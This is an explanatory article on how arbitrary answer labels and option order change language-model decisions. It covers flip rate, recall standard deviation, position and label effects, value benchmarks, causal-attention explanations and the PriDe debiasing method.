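# How arbitrary names, labels and ordering change what AI systems decide

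## What makes a label irrelevant, and what is invariance to relabeling?

AI systems often have to pick one item from a list, such as the answer to an exam question, the applicant to interview, the better of two essays or the next tool to use. The items have labels, like letters, numbers or names, and appear in some order. In many of these tasks, neither the labels nor the order affects which item is right, so swapping the labels or shuffling the list should not change the decision. It often does, and researchers have found such changes in multiple-choice tests, hiring decisions, tool choice, text grading and groups of AI systems that work together.

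A large language model, the kind of program behind most chatbots, reads its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) points out that anyone giving a model an unordered set of options must therefore put them in some order. People add labels for convenience, because a letter makes a short reply, but numbering the options also implies a ranking of sorts. In a working system, nobody may have chosen the order. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as clicking or searching, usually gets its options in whatever order a tool registry or page layout supplies. If the order affects the agent's decision, redesigning the page can change that decision, and so can anyone who controls the layout.

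### Four kinds of label

Labels on such lists are bare symbols, names with associations, claims of identity, or simply places in the list.

A bare symbol, such as A, 0 or "Agent 3", only identifies an item, and a random string is the purest case. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave options names like xg6a6 in three typed decision models, which return a probability for each option in a declared set instead of generating text. The results with random strings were much like those with 0/1 and A/B. But a symbol that seems meaningless to a person can still affect a model's decisions. In Open-Jev, one of the three models, swapping the definitions of A and B changed 26.0% of decisions, while swapping those of 0 and 1 changed 3.6%. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions token frequency as one possible reason for a preference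 for particular letters, since A may be more common than D in English text.

Names such as "yes", "rejected" or a person's first name carry meanings from ordinary use, whatever meaning a task gives them. If the written definition of an option called "yes" amounts to no, the model has two conflicting cues.

A claim of identity, such as "written by model X", "self" or "peer", states who an agent or an author is, and it can be false. In one exchange from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent built on a GPT-OSS model was told that it was a "Gemma". It voted for another agent with the same tag and gave the shared tag as its reason, but the other agent was actually a Qwen model. Real model names also carry more information than a tag like "Agent-A". The name "GPT-OSS 120B", for example, conveys a brand, a family and a parameter count, according to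 *"Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?"* (2026).

An option's position works as a label even though nobody writes it down. A model can choose an option more often because it is listed first, last or in between, just as it can because of the option's letter.

### When a label is irrelevant

An irrelevant label is a name, number, letter or tag that carries no information about the correct decision. Whether a label is irrelevant depends on the task. A shopper who knows nothing else about two kettles can reasonably treat the brand as evidence of quality, but a marker who grades two essays on their wording should ignore the writers' names. Similarly, the tag "From the operator" should not affect an essay's grade, but it may be what should determine whether an agent follows an instruction.

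Sometimes the person who sets the task decides whether a label is relevant. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) describe each option as reaching the model through two channels, a short label and a written definition. If a support desk names an option "billing" and gives no definition, the model has only the name to tell it what the option means. Once a definition states the rule, the name is there only so that software can read the answer.

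Order also matters in some tasks and not in others. Shuffling the steps of a recipe ruins it. When de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested models on science problems with the facts rearranged, they expected stable answers only where the facts were logically independent. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) makes a similar distinction for names. A model using the rule "return whatever followed this symbol last time" can solve the sequence a b … a just as easily after every a is replaced with u and every b with v. If the answer depends on a memorized fact about the particular symbols, the same replacement changes the task.

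Some multiple-choice options cannot be reordered freely because they refer to the other options. "All of the above", for example, makes no sense at the top of the list. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found 78 questions with options of this type in their sample of MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects. Such an option was the correct answer in 41 of these questions, and in 37 of those it was option D. These questions can make a model's accuracy uneven across letters even when the model has no preference for a position. When GPT-4.1 mini scored each option separately, and so could not favor a position, it still got only 77.4% of the questions with answer D right. That figure rose to 82.6% after excluding questions whose correct answer was an option of this type.

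### Invariance and equivariance

Relabeling means replacing or swapping labels consistently everywhere they occur while leaving the content unchanged. If an option reads "both A and B", the letters inside it must change too.

To state what should happen next, write a question x as a list of pairs, each made of a label and a content. Let f(x) be the label the model returns, and let content(f(x)) be the text beside that label in the version of the question the model received. Let p be a permutation, a rule that assigns each option's label to another option, and p·x the question after the change. The model is invariant if, for every p,

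content(f(p·x)) = content(f(x)).

The chosen content stays the same. For that to happen the returned letter has to move, and it has to move exactly as p moved the labels:

f(p·x) = p(f(x)).

Mathematicians call this second property equivariance. When the contents are distinct, the two equations describe the same behavior, one in terms of what the model chose and the other in terms of what it returned.

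Suppose a model is asked which city lies furthest north, with A for Oslo, B for Madrid and C for Cairo, and it returns A. The cities then each move down one line, with the last going to the top, while the letters stay in place, so A is Cairo, B is Oslo and C is Madrid. An equivariant model now returns B, because Oslo's label has changed from A to B. A model that returns A again looks consistent, but its answer has changed from Oslo to Cairo. If the cities move once more, A is Madrid, and a third reply of "A" names a third city. For this reason, Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, count changes by content and never by letter. An invariant model can still be wrong. One that always picks Cairo returns C, then A, then B across the three orderings, and is wrong each time.

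The failure also occurs outside toy examples. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) gave Laya, a small open typed decision model, a Korean message asking for a table at a quiet restaurant and had it classify the message as billing, technical or other. Laya chose a different option under each of three orderings. Khan and L describe such cases as typical of short messages with two plausible options, where the choice depends on position rather than content.

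Some definitions require more than a stable top choice. Huang and colleagues call a decision rule order-invariant only if the entire set of probabilities is the same for every order. A model that gives Oslo 90% in one order and 51% in another chooses Oslo both times but doesn't meet this definition. The difference matters when a system acts only above some probability threshold. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) proves the corresponding equivariance for its own design, meaning that permuting the options permutes the output probabilities in the same way. For systems that learn categories from labeled examples in the input, *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) gives the condition g(S^σ, x) = σ(g(S, x)), where σ renames the categories in the examples S. That paper's system encodes its categories at random, so the equality holds for the distribution of outputs and not for each run.

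In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study groups of agents that share one policy and refer to each other by arbitrary handles. They prove that if a consistent renaming changes only the names in what each agent sees, what it decides and how the software carries messages, then the group's whole history also stays the same apart from the names. The guarantee fails if even one component sorts agents by number.

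### Telling a label effect from a position effect

Moving Oslo in the example changed both its letter and its position. A model that returned A both times might favor the letter A, which would be a label effect, or the top line, which would be a position effect. Changing one while holding the other fixed distinguishes the two effects. The table gives the replies of three imaginary models, one that chooses by content, one that always picks the letter A and one that always picks the top line.

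| What changes | List as shown | Goes by content | Always picks A | Always picks the top line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A Oslo, B Madrid, C Cairo | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo |
| Letter and place | A Cairo, B Oslo, C Madrid | Oslo | Cairo | Cairo |
| Letter only | B Oslo, C Madrid, A Cairo | Oslo | Cairo | Oslo |
| Place only | C Cairo, A Oslo, B Madrid | Oslo | Oslo | Cairo |

The most common test, which shuffles the contents under fixed letters, cannot distinguish between the last two models. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* describes this limitation in its own experiment, which moved the correct answer through positions A to D.

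*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested all three changes on real models, using reversal. On MMLU, reversing only the letters changed 24.2% of GPT-3.5's answers, and reversing only the order changed 31.0%. Reversing the contents under fixed letters, which alters both, changed 28.8%. This is less than the change from order alone, so the two effects can partly cancel. A small change under an ordinary shuffle therefore does not show that both effects are small.

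In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had attributed the problem mainly to the letters, for a model of the same family. Scrambling the letters hardly changed how unevenly the model's accuracy was spread across them, while removing the letters nearly evened it out. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Zheng and colleagues measured unevenness across the whole test, while Wei and colleagues counted individual changed answers. A model can change many answers without favoring any one letter. Both manipulations also have side effects. A list labeled B, D, A, C looks odd, which may itself lower accuracy, and without letters the model has to answer in a different form.

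Removing the letters from answer options also changes a model's preference for certain positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models write their own multiple-choice questions, they put the correct answer first more often if the options have no letters. The letters had apparently reduced this tendency. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) removed the letters for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and its answers became more consistent but still depended on the order of the options.

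Khan and L separated the effects of place and letter more cleanly. They gave Laya options with identical descriptions and assigned the letters to places at random, so the content gave no reason to choose one option over another. With twelve options, an even split would give each place 8.3%, but Laya's shares ranged from 4% to 18%. It also separately preferred some letters to others. After they retrained it with a layout in which every option starts from the same position number, the preference among places almost vanished but a preference among letters remained, which is good evidence that the two effects are separate.

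Instructions raise the same problem with a third factor. An operator's policy normally comes first, is sent in a "system" message with its own technical role, and has a heading that names it. If a model disobeys the policy, any of these could be the reason. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) kept the text fixed and varied the delivery for 14 open models, most of them run both with and without step-by-step thinking. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file location, when instructions conflicted, models followed a policy placed first less often if it was a real system message than if it was an ordinary user message with a heading. This held in all 26 configurations, and a test that changed position, role and heading together would have missed it.

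The order of the other options can affect whether a model chooses an option, even when that option keeps its letter and position. Huang and colleagues took questions with 20 options and had Qwen3-8B judge each option alone. They then shuffled only the options it ranked below its top three. This changed 15.3% of the answers, close to the 17.8% that changed when they shuffled all the options.

### Minimal pairs, rotations and the noise floor

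A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the label under test. Azizi and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a typed decision model try the simplest version, which is to ask the same question twice with only the option names changed and compare the probabilities. Swapping meaningful names can make the request contradict itself, for example by putting "hold" beside the definition of "escalate". Swapping A and B doesn't cause this problem, so Sun and colleagues used pairs like 0/1 as a control to measure how many decisions change merely because the definitions have switched places.

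Cyclic rotation moves every option along by the same number of places. With K options numbered from 0, rotation s puts option j at position (j + s) mod K, so the K rotations put each option in each position once. For three options, the rotations are (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b). These are three of the six possible orders, and none puts a directly before c, so a model whose choice changes only when a directly precedes c would pass a test that uses only rotations. The flip rate, which is the share of questions where the model's chosen content changes, is therefore at least as high over all orders as over the rotations, as Ok and colleagues note.

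Some models give different answers when the same input is sent again. The noise floor is how often this happens, and a label or position effect has to exceed it. Sun and colleagues sent 300 questions twice to Jev, a commercial typed decision model, and at most 1.33% of the decisions changed. Swapping the definitions of options named 0 and 1 changed 2.08% of decisions on their full set of questions, which is only slightly more. GPT-6 Luna answered a repeated request identically when Huang and colleagues tested it, but shuffling the options changed 13.2% of its answers on average over five test sets.

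## How much do answer letters and option order change a model's answers?

In 2023, researchers found that reordering the options of a multiple-choice test could change a language model's score drastically. Recent models are less sensitive to order. In an October 2026 comparison on hard exam questions, six recent models changed their answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often when the researchers reordered the options than when they repeated the same request. Small models still change their answers far more, as do the typed decision models described above. Little of this is visible in an ordinary accuracy score for either group.

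### The first measurements

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in 2023 that accuracy differed by roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark, when they reordered the options. They suspected that a model is most sensitive to order when it is unsure between its top two or three choices, according to the summary in Khan, L and Misri (2026), *Bits or permutations?*

In the same year, Zheng and colleagues found that models chose some letters more often than others, and that the most common choice differed from model to model. On a balanced sample of 1,000 questions, LLaMA-30B answered A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), gives these figures in its literature review.

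A model that tends to pick one answer letter scores better when the correct answers are under that letter. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested this in *SCOPE* on Claude 3 Haiku with MMLU questions. When they moved the correct answers to the positions the model chose least, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

They also tested two remedies, removing the letters and shuffling the order. The table gives Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy with neither remedy, each one alone, and both together.

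| | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| With letters | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Without letters | 67.1% | 23.8% |

Removing the answer letters alone, or shuffling the options alone, made the model's choices more even across positions and barely lowered its accuracy. Doing both made the choices most even, but accuracy fell to 23.8%, about what guessing gives on four options. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the model had relied on letters and order as shortcuts. This is hard to believe, because the model did well when only one change was made, and shuffling does not reduce other models to guessing. An error in matching unlettered replies to the shuffled options would also produce chance accuracy and an even spread, so the 23.8% is weak evidence about what the model knows.

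### Flip rate and recall standard deviation

The flip rate is one measure of what accuracy leaves out. With cyclic rotations of the answer options, a question counts as flipped if the model does not choose the same content in every rotation.

The other is the recall standard deviation, or RStd, which measures how much accuracy depends on where the correct answer stands. Let A_j be the model's accuracy when the correct answer is at position j, let Ā be the average of these figures, and let K be the number of positions. Then

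RStd = √( (1/K) · Σ_j (A_j − Ā)² ).

Zheng and colleagues introduced RStd for tests run in a single order. With only one order, RStd compares different questions at each position, so it can be high just because the questions whose correct answer is D are harder. Hanna and Feng pool the answers from all rotations, so each question's correct answer appears in every position once.

The two measures can give completely different results. In this invented example, a model answers each of five questions four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn.

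| Question | Correct answer at A | At B | At C | At D | Does the choice flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | no |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right | yes |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | yes |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right | yes |
| 5 | right | right | right | wrong | yes |
| Result | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 4 of 5 |

The flip rate is 80%, but accuracy is 80% at every position, so RStd is zero. Suppose a second model gets questions 2 to 5 wrong only when the correct answer is at D. Its overall accuracy and flip rate are also 80%, but its accuracy by position is 100%, 100%, 100% and 20%, which gives an RStd of √((20² + 20² + 20² + 60²)/4), or 34.6 points. A third model always gets the same four questions right and always picks the same wrong answer to the fifth. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its flip rate and RStd are both zero.

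Ok and colleagues prove that when every option appears equally often in every position, RStd equals the flip rate multiplied by the spread, across positions, of accuracy on the questions whose answers flip. In the second model, that accuracy is 100%, 100%, 100% and 0%, a spread of 43.3 points. Multiplying this by the flip rate of 0.8 gives an RStd of 34.6. RStd can therefore be low either because few answers flip or because many flip without favoring any position.

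Which measure matters more depends on the use. Someone who compares two models on a large test may care mostly about RStd, since a model with a high value can score better or worse depending on which letters mark the correct answers. Someone who asks a model for one decision needs the flip rate, because there are no other questions over which errors could balance out.

### Four small models, with and without reasoning

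Hanna and Feng measured accuracy, flip rate and RStd for GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and all 1,172 test questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. In the direct condition they asked the model for only a letter, and in the reasoning condition they asked it to reason briefly step by step and then give its final answer. They kept the letters in place and rotated the option contents, so the flips combine label and position effects.

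The table gives the results for direct prompts, with RStd in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU RStd | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate | ARC RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.02 | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.42 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.29 | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.56 | 77.2% | 30.0% | 2.26 |

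On MMLU, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer to more than a fifth of the questions when the options were reordered, even though its accuracy was almost the same at every position (RStd 0.42). GPT-4.1 mini changed its answers slightly less often, although its RStd was nearly five times as high.

Reasoning improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, all but Claude on ARC-Challenge. Its effect on stability was much less consistent. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate fell by 7.2 points, while Qwen's rose by 2.5. Reasoning removed most of Llama's bias toward particular positions but left its individual answers about as unstable as before. Llama's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 65.6% and its RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but its flip rate went only from 54.7% to 53.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Dividing RStd by the flip rate, as Ok and colleagues' formula allows,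 shows that Llama's accuracy on the questions that flipped varied across positions by about 10 points without reasoning and about 1.5 points with it.

These flip rates probably overstate the effect of order somewhat. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to make replies repeatable, but commercial services do not guarantee identical replies even at that setting. Hanna and Feng repeated requests on only 100 questions per test, and they did not subtract the rate at which answers changed between identical requests. They also used only one wording for each type of prompt, and all four models are small by 2026 standards.

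### Stronger models

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It uses 1,700 questions, each with 4 to 32 options, from SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, and LEXam, a set of law exam questions. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. It also answered the original version eight times, which shows how much its answers vary over the same number of requests when the order doesn't change. Each option kept its identifier when it moved, so the experiment tests the effect of order, not letters.

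Six of the models were text-generating language models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all set to low reasoning effort. GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer at least once on 18.0% of questions when given the same request eight times, and on 19.1% when given the options in eight different orders. So nearly all the instability that a reordering test would find in this model appears without any reordering. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was much less stable, but the difference between repetition and reordering was similarly small. It changed its answer at least once on 46.3% of questions under repetition and on 51.1% under reordering.

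The typed decision models showed the opposite pattern. The two versions of Jev, the commercial model introduced earlier, repeated their answers more reliably than any of the six language models, but gave different answers on about 26 percentage points more questions when the order changed. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, an open imitation of Jev, chose the same option in all eight identical requests for each of the 1,700 questions, but it lost 23.2% of its initially correct answers when the order changed.

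Song and colleagues' results also show how an accuracy score hides these changes. When the option order changes, some right answers become wrong and some wrong answers become right, and accuracy reflects only the difference. Switches between two wrong options don't affect it. When the order was reversed, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 right answers, gained 62 and switched between wrong options 52 times, so 170 answers changed for a net gain of six. GLM-5.3-Flash changed 620 answers for a net gain of 26. Across all eight orders, no language model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 points.

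To compare the models on equal terms, Song and colleagues looked at 487 questions that all six language models and both versions of Jev had answered correctly in the original order. GPT-6.1-sol got 98.4% of these right in all eight orders, Gemini 3.8 Flash 97.7%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 96.1% and GLM-5.3-Flash 69.6%. Some of the errors would have occurred even if the questions had been repeated in the same order, especially for GLM-5.3-Flash.

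Models seem to be less consistent when the list of options is long. On the law questions, all eight models changed their answers more often with 32 options than with four. Jev's share of changed answers rose from about 21% to about 70%, and GLM-5.3-Flash's reached 97.6%. The longer lists came with different questions, though, so the number of options may not be the only cause.

Some recent results are less favorable to language models. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna's answers depended on order, even though it always gave the same reply when a request was repeated. Models released around the same time can also differ. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the options of legal questions without the questions themselves, and put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. GPT-5.6 chose each position almost equally often and scored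 about 50% wherever the correct answer stood, while a Claude Sonnet model clearly favored some positions. Guessing would score 25%, so shuffling the options does not stop a model from recognizing some correct answers without reading the question.

### Is the bias limited to middling accuracy?

In a 2026 study, Tamba tested four commercial models with the answers in every possible order. According to Khan and colleagues' summary of the abstract, position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. If the finding held generally, a tester could skip checking for position bias on very easy and very hard tests.

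The upper limit has a simple arithmetical explanation. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K rotations, so a model with few wrong answers can have few flips. Ok and colleagues write the limit as

flip rate ≤ K(1 − accuracy),

with accuracy averaged over all the rotations. With four options, a model that is 95% accurate can flip on at most 20% of questions, and one that is 99% accurate on at most 4%. A test that is too easy will thus make any model look stable. The same model may flip often on harder material, as GPT-4.1 mini did when it went from ARC-Challenge to MMLU. The limit is not the only reason that accurate models flip less. Across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate, and the relation held even where the limit ruled nothing out.

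The lower limit of 60% is doubtful, because models can also show bias below it. A model that always answers A gets 25% accuracy on a balanced four-option test, and its bias is as strong as possible. Real models show this too. Khan and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on four benchmarks and found an average accuracy of 49.4%. Its choice differed in 42% of the pairs of option orders they compared, and about 15% of its answers would have had to move to another position for its answers to be spread evenly across positions. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, which had 67.4% accuracy, the figures were 28% and 7%.

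The bias grew when Khan and colleagues compressed the smaller model to 4 bits per weight, which cut its accuracy to 35.1%. On a question about what would be most useful at home during a power failure, the original model chose flashlights and extra batteries in all four rotations. The compressed model answered A every time, whether A was flashlights and batteries, hats and sunscreen, raincoats and umbrellas, or insect spray and jackets.

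*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) also found the bias at low accuracy, in models that choose among proposed answers to questions about videos. The relation between accuracy and a preference for the first option depended on one weak model, Phi-3.5-Vision, and did not appear among the capable models. Together, these results suggest that the 60% limit is specific to the four models and the tests in Tamba's study, and that weak models need checking at least as much as middling ones.

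### When the test measures values

A test of values has no correct answers, so researchers cannot compute accuracy or RStd. They can then think a model prefers a value when it actually prefers the label attached to it.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the answer labels reversed nearly all of LLaMA2-7B-chat's apparent moral preferences. An earlier study by Takemoto had asked language models what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when any choice would kill someone. The models had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2", and Takemoto inferred preferences from the replies, such as whether they would rather spare the young or the old, the many or the few. Oh and Demberg reproduced the results for LLaMA2-7B-chat with 50,000 dilemmas, then changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now almost always chose (B)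 or declined to choose.

The reversal was partly due to how the dilemmas were generated. When the two groups differed in size, for example, Case 1 spared the larger group about three times as often as Case 2. Case 1 also spared men more often than women, and older people more often than younger ones. A model that simply preferred the first case would therefore have seemed to value larger groups, men and older people more, while a preference for (B) would have suggested the opposite values.

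Oh and Demberg generated new dilemmas in which each case was equally likely to spare either group. Changing the labels still altered 53.2% of LLaMA2-7B's answers, 38.3% of Mistral-7B's, 36.4% of LLaMA3-8B's and 19.8% of LLaMA3.1-70B's. Two random guesses between two options would differ half the time, so LLaMA2-7B was no more consistent than random guessing. Some of the changes must be noise, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which makes replies vary. The models are also old now. The largest was the most consistent, but it gave the same answer under all 16 wordings of the prompt in only 12.6% of dilemmas.

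The models did much better when one option killed people and the other spared them, so they could follow the task. Their unstable answers to the dilemmas fit what Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspect, that order and labels matter most when a model doesn't clearly favor one option. This is a problem for tests of values, which use close choices on purpose.

In Oh and Demberg's tests, swapping only the option labels changed 10% of Mistral-7B's answers, while swapping the contents under fixed labels changed 78%. If they counted an answer as changed when the model chose different content, Mistral-7B was mostly following a place in the list. Oh and Demberg attribute the results to a preference for a label, but a model that followed a label would have chosen different content in both tests.

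The same problem affects GYROval, the benchmark of cultural values by Didenko and colleagues. It has 224 distinct scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. For instance, one measures religious against secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on a designated side. Didenko and colleagues could identify that side automatically in 141 items, and in 129 of them (91.5%) it was Option 2. A model that always answered "Option 2" would therefore seem to hold strong and consistent values.

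Didenko and colleagues kept the option order fixed in their main run of 20 models, after a pilot had found no substantial order effect. The pilot's records do not give its size or the models used, so it is weak evidence that order does not matter. In the main run, the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and temperatures. This stability does not rule out a preference for Option 2, because the options never changed places and such a preference could have raised a model's score each time.

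Didenko and colleagues plan to rerun part of the test with the options in both orders. They list three checks that work without an answer key: whether a model picks each position half the time across both orders, how often its choice flips when the options swap places, and how consistently it favors a position.

Randomizing the answer order from the start avoids much of this problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which asks models to choose among responses to international crises, shuffles the five answers separately for every run. In 29,580 runs on escalation, Claude chose the first answer 22.1% of the time and each of the others between 18.8% and 20.0%, compared with 20% for an even split. This preference for the first answer is far too consistent to be chance, but it could not favor any particular response on average because each was equally likely to come first.

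## Why do models respond to order and labels?

Most language models process each option using only the text that comes before it, and many also favor certain answer letters whatever the options are. These tendencies rarely matter when the model rates one option clearly above the rest, but they can decide the answer when two options are close. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect comes from the letters and how much from the options' positions in the list.

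### Reading in one direction

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens, giving some more weight than others. In most language models attention is causal, so a token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. The representation of option A therefore contains nothing about options B, C and D, while that of option D can reflect all three. If the options at A and D swap places, both representations change. The model picks its answer at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on every option but cannot change the options' representations.

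In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models on four reading tests. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Unfamiliarity with the second order explains little of this drop, since five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models could also still repeat the options accurately, so the drop wasn't caused by forgetting them.

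Ok and Lee then intervened inside the models. With the passage first, blocking the options from attending to it lowered accuracy to 42.5%. With the passage last, replacing the options' representations with ones computed when the passage came first raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the gap between the two orders, probably because the reasoning comes after the whole prompt and can draw on the passage and the options together.

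These interventions are strong evidence that causal attention makes order matter. But they probably overstate the effect of reordering only the options, because a reading question depends on its passage far more than one option usually depends on another.

### Depth and distance

Causal attention also gives early tokens more routes to influence later ones. Suppose three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and everything before them. After one layer, the third token's mix comes equally from all three. Half of the second token's representation now comes from the first token, so the next layer passes on the first token's information both directly and through the second token. The first token makes up 61% of the third token's mix after two layers and 79% after three. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this share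 approaches 100% as layers are added, if the model's weights stay within certain bounds.

The effect is not necessarily that extreme in real transformers, because each layer also carries over the token's own earlier representation. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes this carry-over and finds that tokens at the start and end of the input often have more influence than those in the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its theory's average error in predicting each token's influence was about 85% smaller than that of a theory with attention alone.

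Models also use position encodings, which mark each token's position. In a widely used type, rotary position encoding (RoPE), the model rotates each token's vector by an angle proportional to the token's position before attention compares the vectors, so the result depends on the distance between tokens. According to *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024), RoPE gives more weight to nearby text, while causal attention generally gives more weight to distant text. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that the weight a token gets under RoPE depends on its content as well as its distance, so the bias toward nearby text is not fixed.

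These theories are better at explaining why position matters than which position a model prefers. When *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* hid the legal questions from the models, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, Pixtral Large chose B 46% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose D 42% of the time. Llama and Pixtral both use causal attention, yet their preferences differ.

A position effect can also occur without causal attention. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. One was based on DeBERTa, a network whose attention runs in both directions, and it strongly favored the last answer choice. All the others favored the first choice over the last.

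### Preferences for certain letters

A model's label prior is the probability it tends to give each letter regardless of the content beside it. One likely source is training data in which some letters are correct more often than others. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

Later training can change a model's prior over answer letters. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on questions with either two or ten options, then tested them on ten-option questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters. Models trained on two options chose A and B too often, while those trained on ten spread their choices more evenly than before training. Symbols can also carry associations from ordinary use. *ABCD* (2026) suggests that "X"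 can bias answers because people often use it to mark something wrong.

A preference can appear without new training data. When Khan and colleagues compressed Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits per weight, the share of its answers that would have to change position to be spread evenly rose from 15% to 53%. When they instead added random noise to the original weights, of the same size as the changes from compression, the share stayed at 15% with one draw of the noise and rose to 37% with another. A model's preference for a letter or position may therefore depend partly on chance differences in its weights.

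### PriDe: estimating the prior and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), which removes a model's prior preference for certain labels without needing the correct answers. It treats the probability of each label as the product of a preference for the label and a belief about the content beside it.

Let d_i be the i-th label of question q, and let o_I(i) be the content that stands beside it in ordering I. PriDe assumes that

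P_observed(d_i | q, I) = P_prior(d_i | q) · P_content(o_I(i) | q) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Neither the prior nor the belief about the contents depends on the ordering.

To estimate the prior, PriDe puts the same question to the model in every cyclic rotation and averages the logarithm of each label's probability:

average over I of log P_observed(d_i | q, I) = log P_prior(d_i | q) + constant.

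The constant is the same for every label because the rotations pair each label with each content exactly once. Exponentiating these averages and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the prior for that question. PriDe does this for a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and averages the resulting priors. For every other question, it asks the model once, divides each label's probability by the average prior and rescales.

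The table works through an invented example with two options and, for simplicity, a sample of one question.

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question, original order | 90% | 10% |
| Sample question, contents swapped | 20% | 80% |
| Geometric mean of the two | 42.4% | 28.3% |
| Estimated prior, after rescaling | 60% | 40% |
| New question, as observed | 55% | 45% |
| Divided by the prior | 0.917 | 1.125 |
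| Corrected answer, after rescaling | 44.9% | 55.1% |

The model originally chose A on the new question, but the correction changes the answer to B. A's 55% is below the 60% that the letter gets on average, so the content beside B has stronger support after correction. If the two contents swapped places, PriDe's formula implies that the uncorrected model would give A 64.8%. It would choose A again, and so select the other content, while the corrected model would select the same content in both orders. With this prior, PriDe reverses an answer only when A's observed probability is between 50% and 60%.

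Zheng and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. When PriDe changed an answer, the model had usually been unsure of it, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two choices. The estimated priors were stable across samples of 2% to 20% of the questions. Priors estimated on one subject also worked on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

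PriDe moves the options' contents while keeping the letters in place, so the "label prior" it estimates includes any preference for a position in the list. With causal attention, an option's representation also depends on the options before it, which conflicts with PriDe's assumption that the model's belief about each option's content doesn't depend on order. Dividing by a fixed prior cannot remove that dependence.

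### Which answers flip, and where they go

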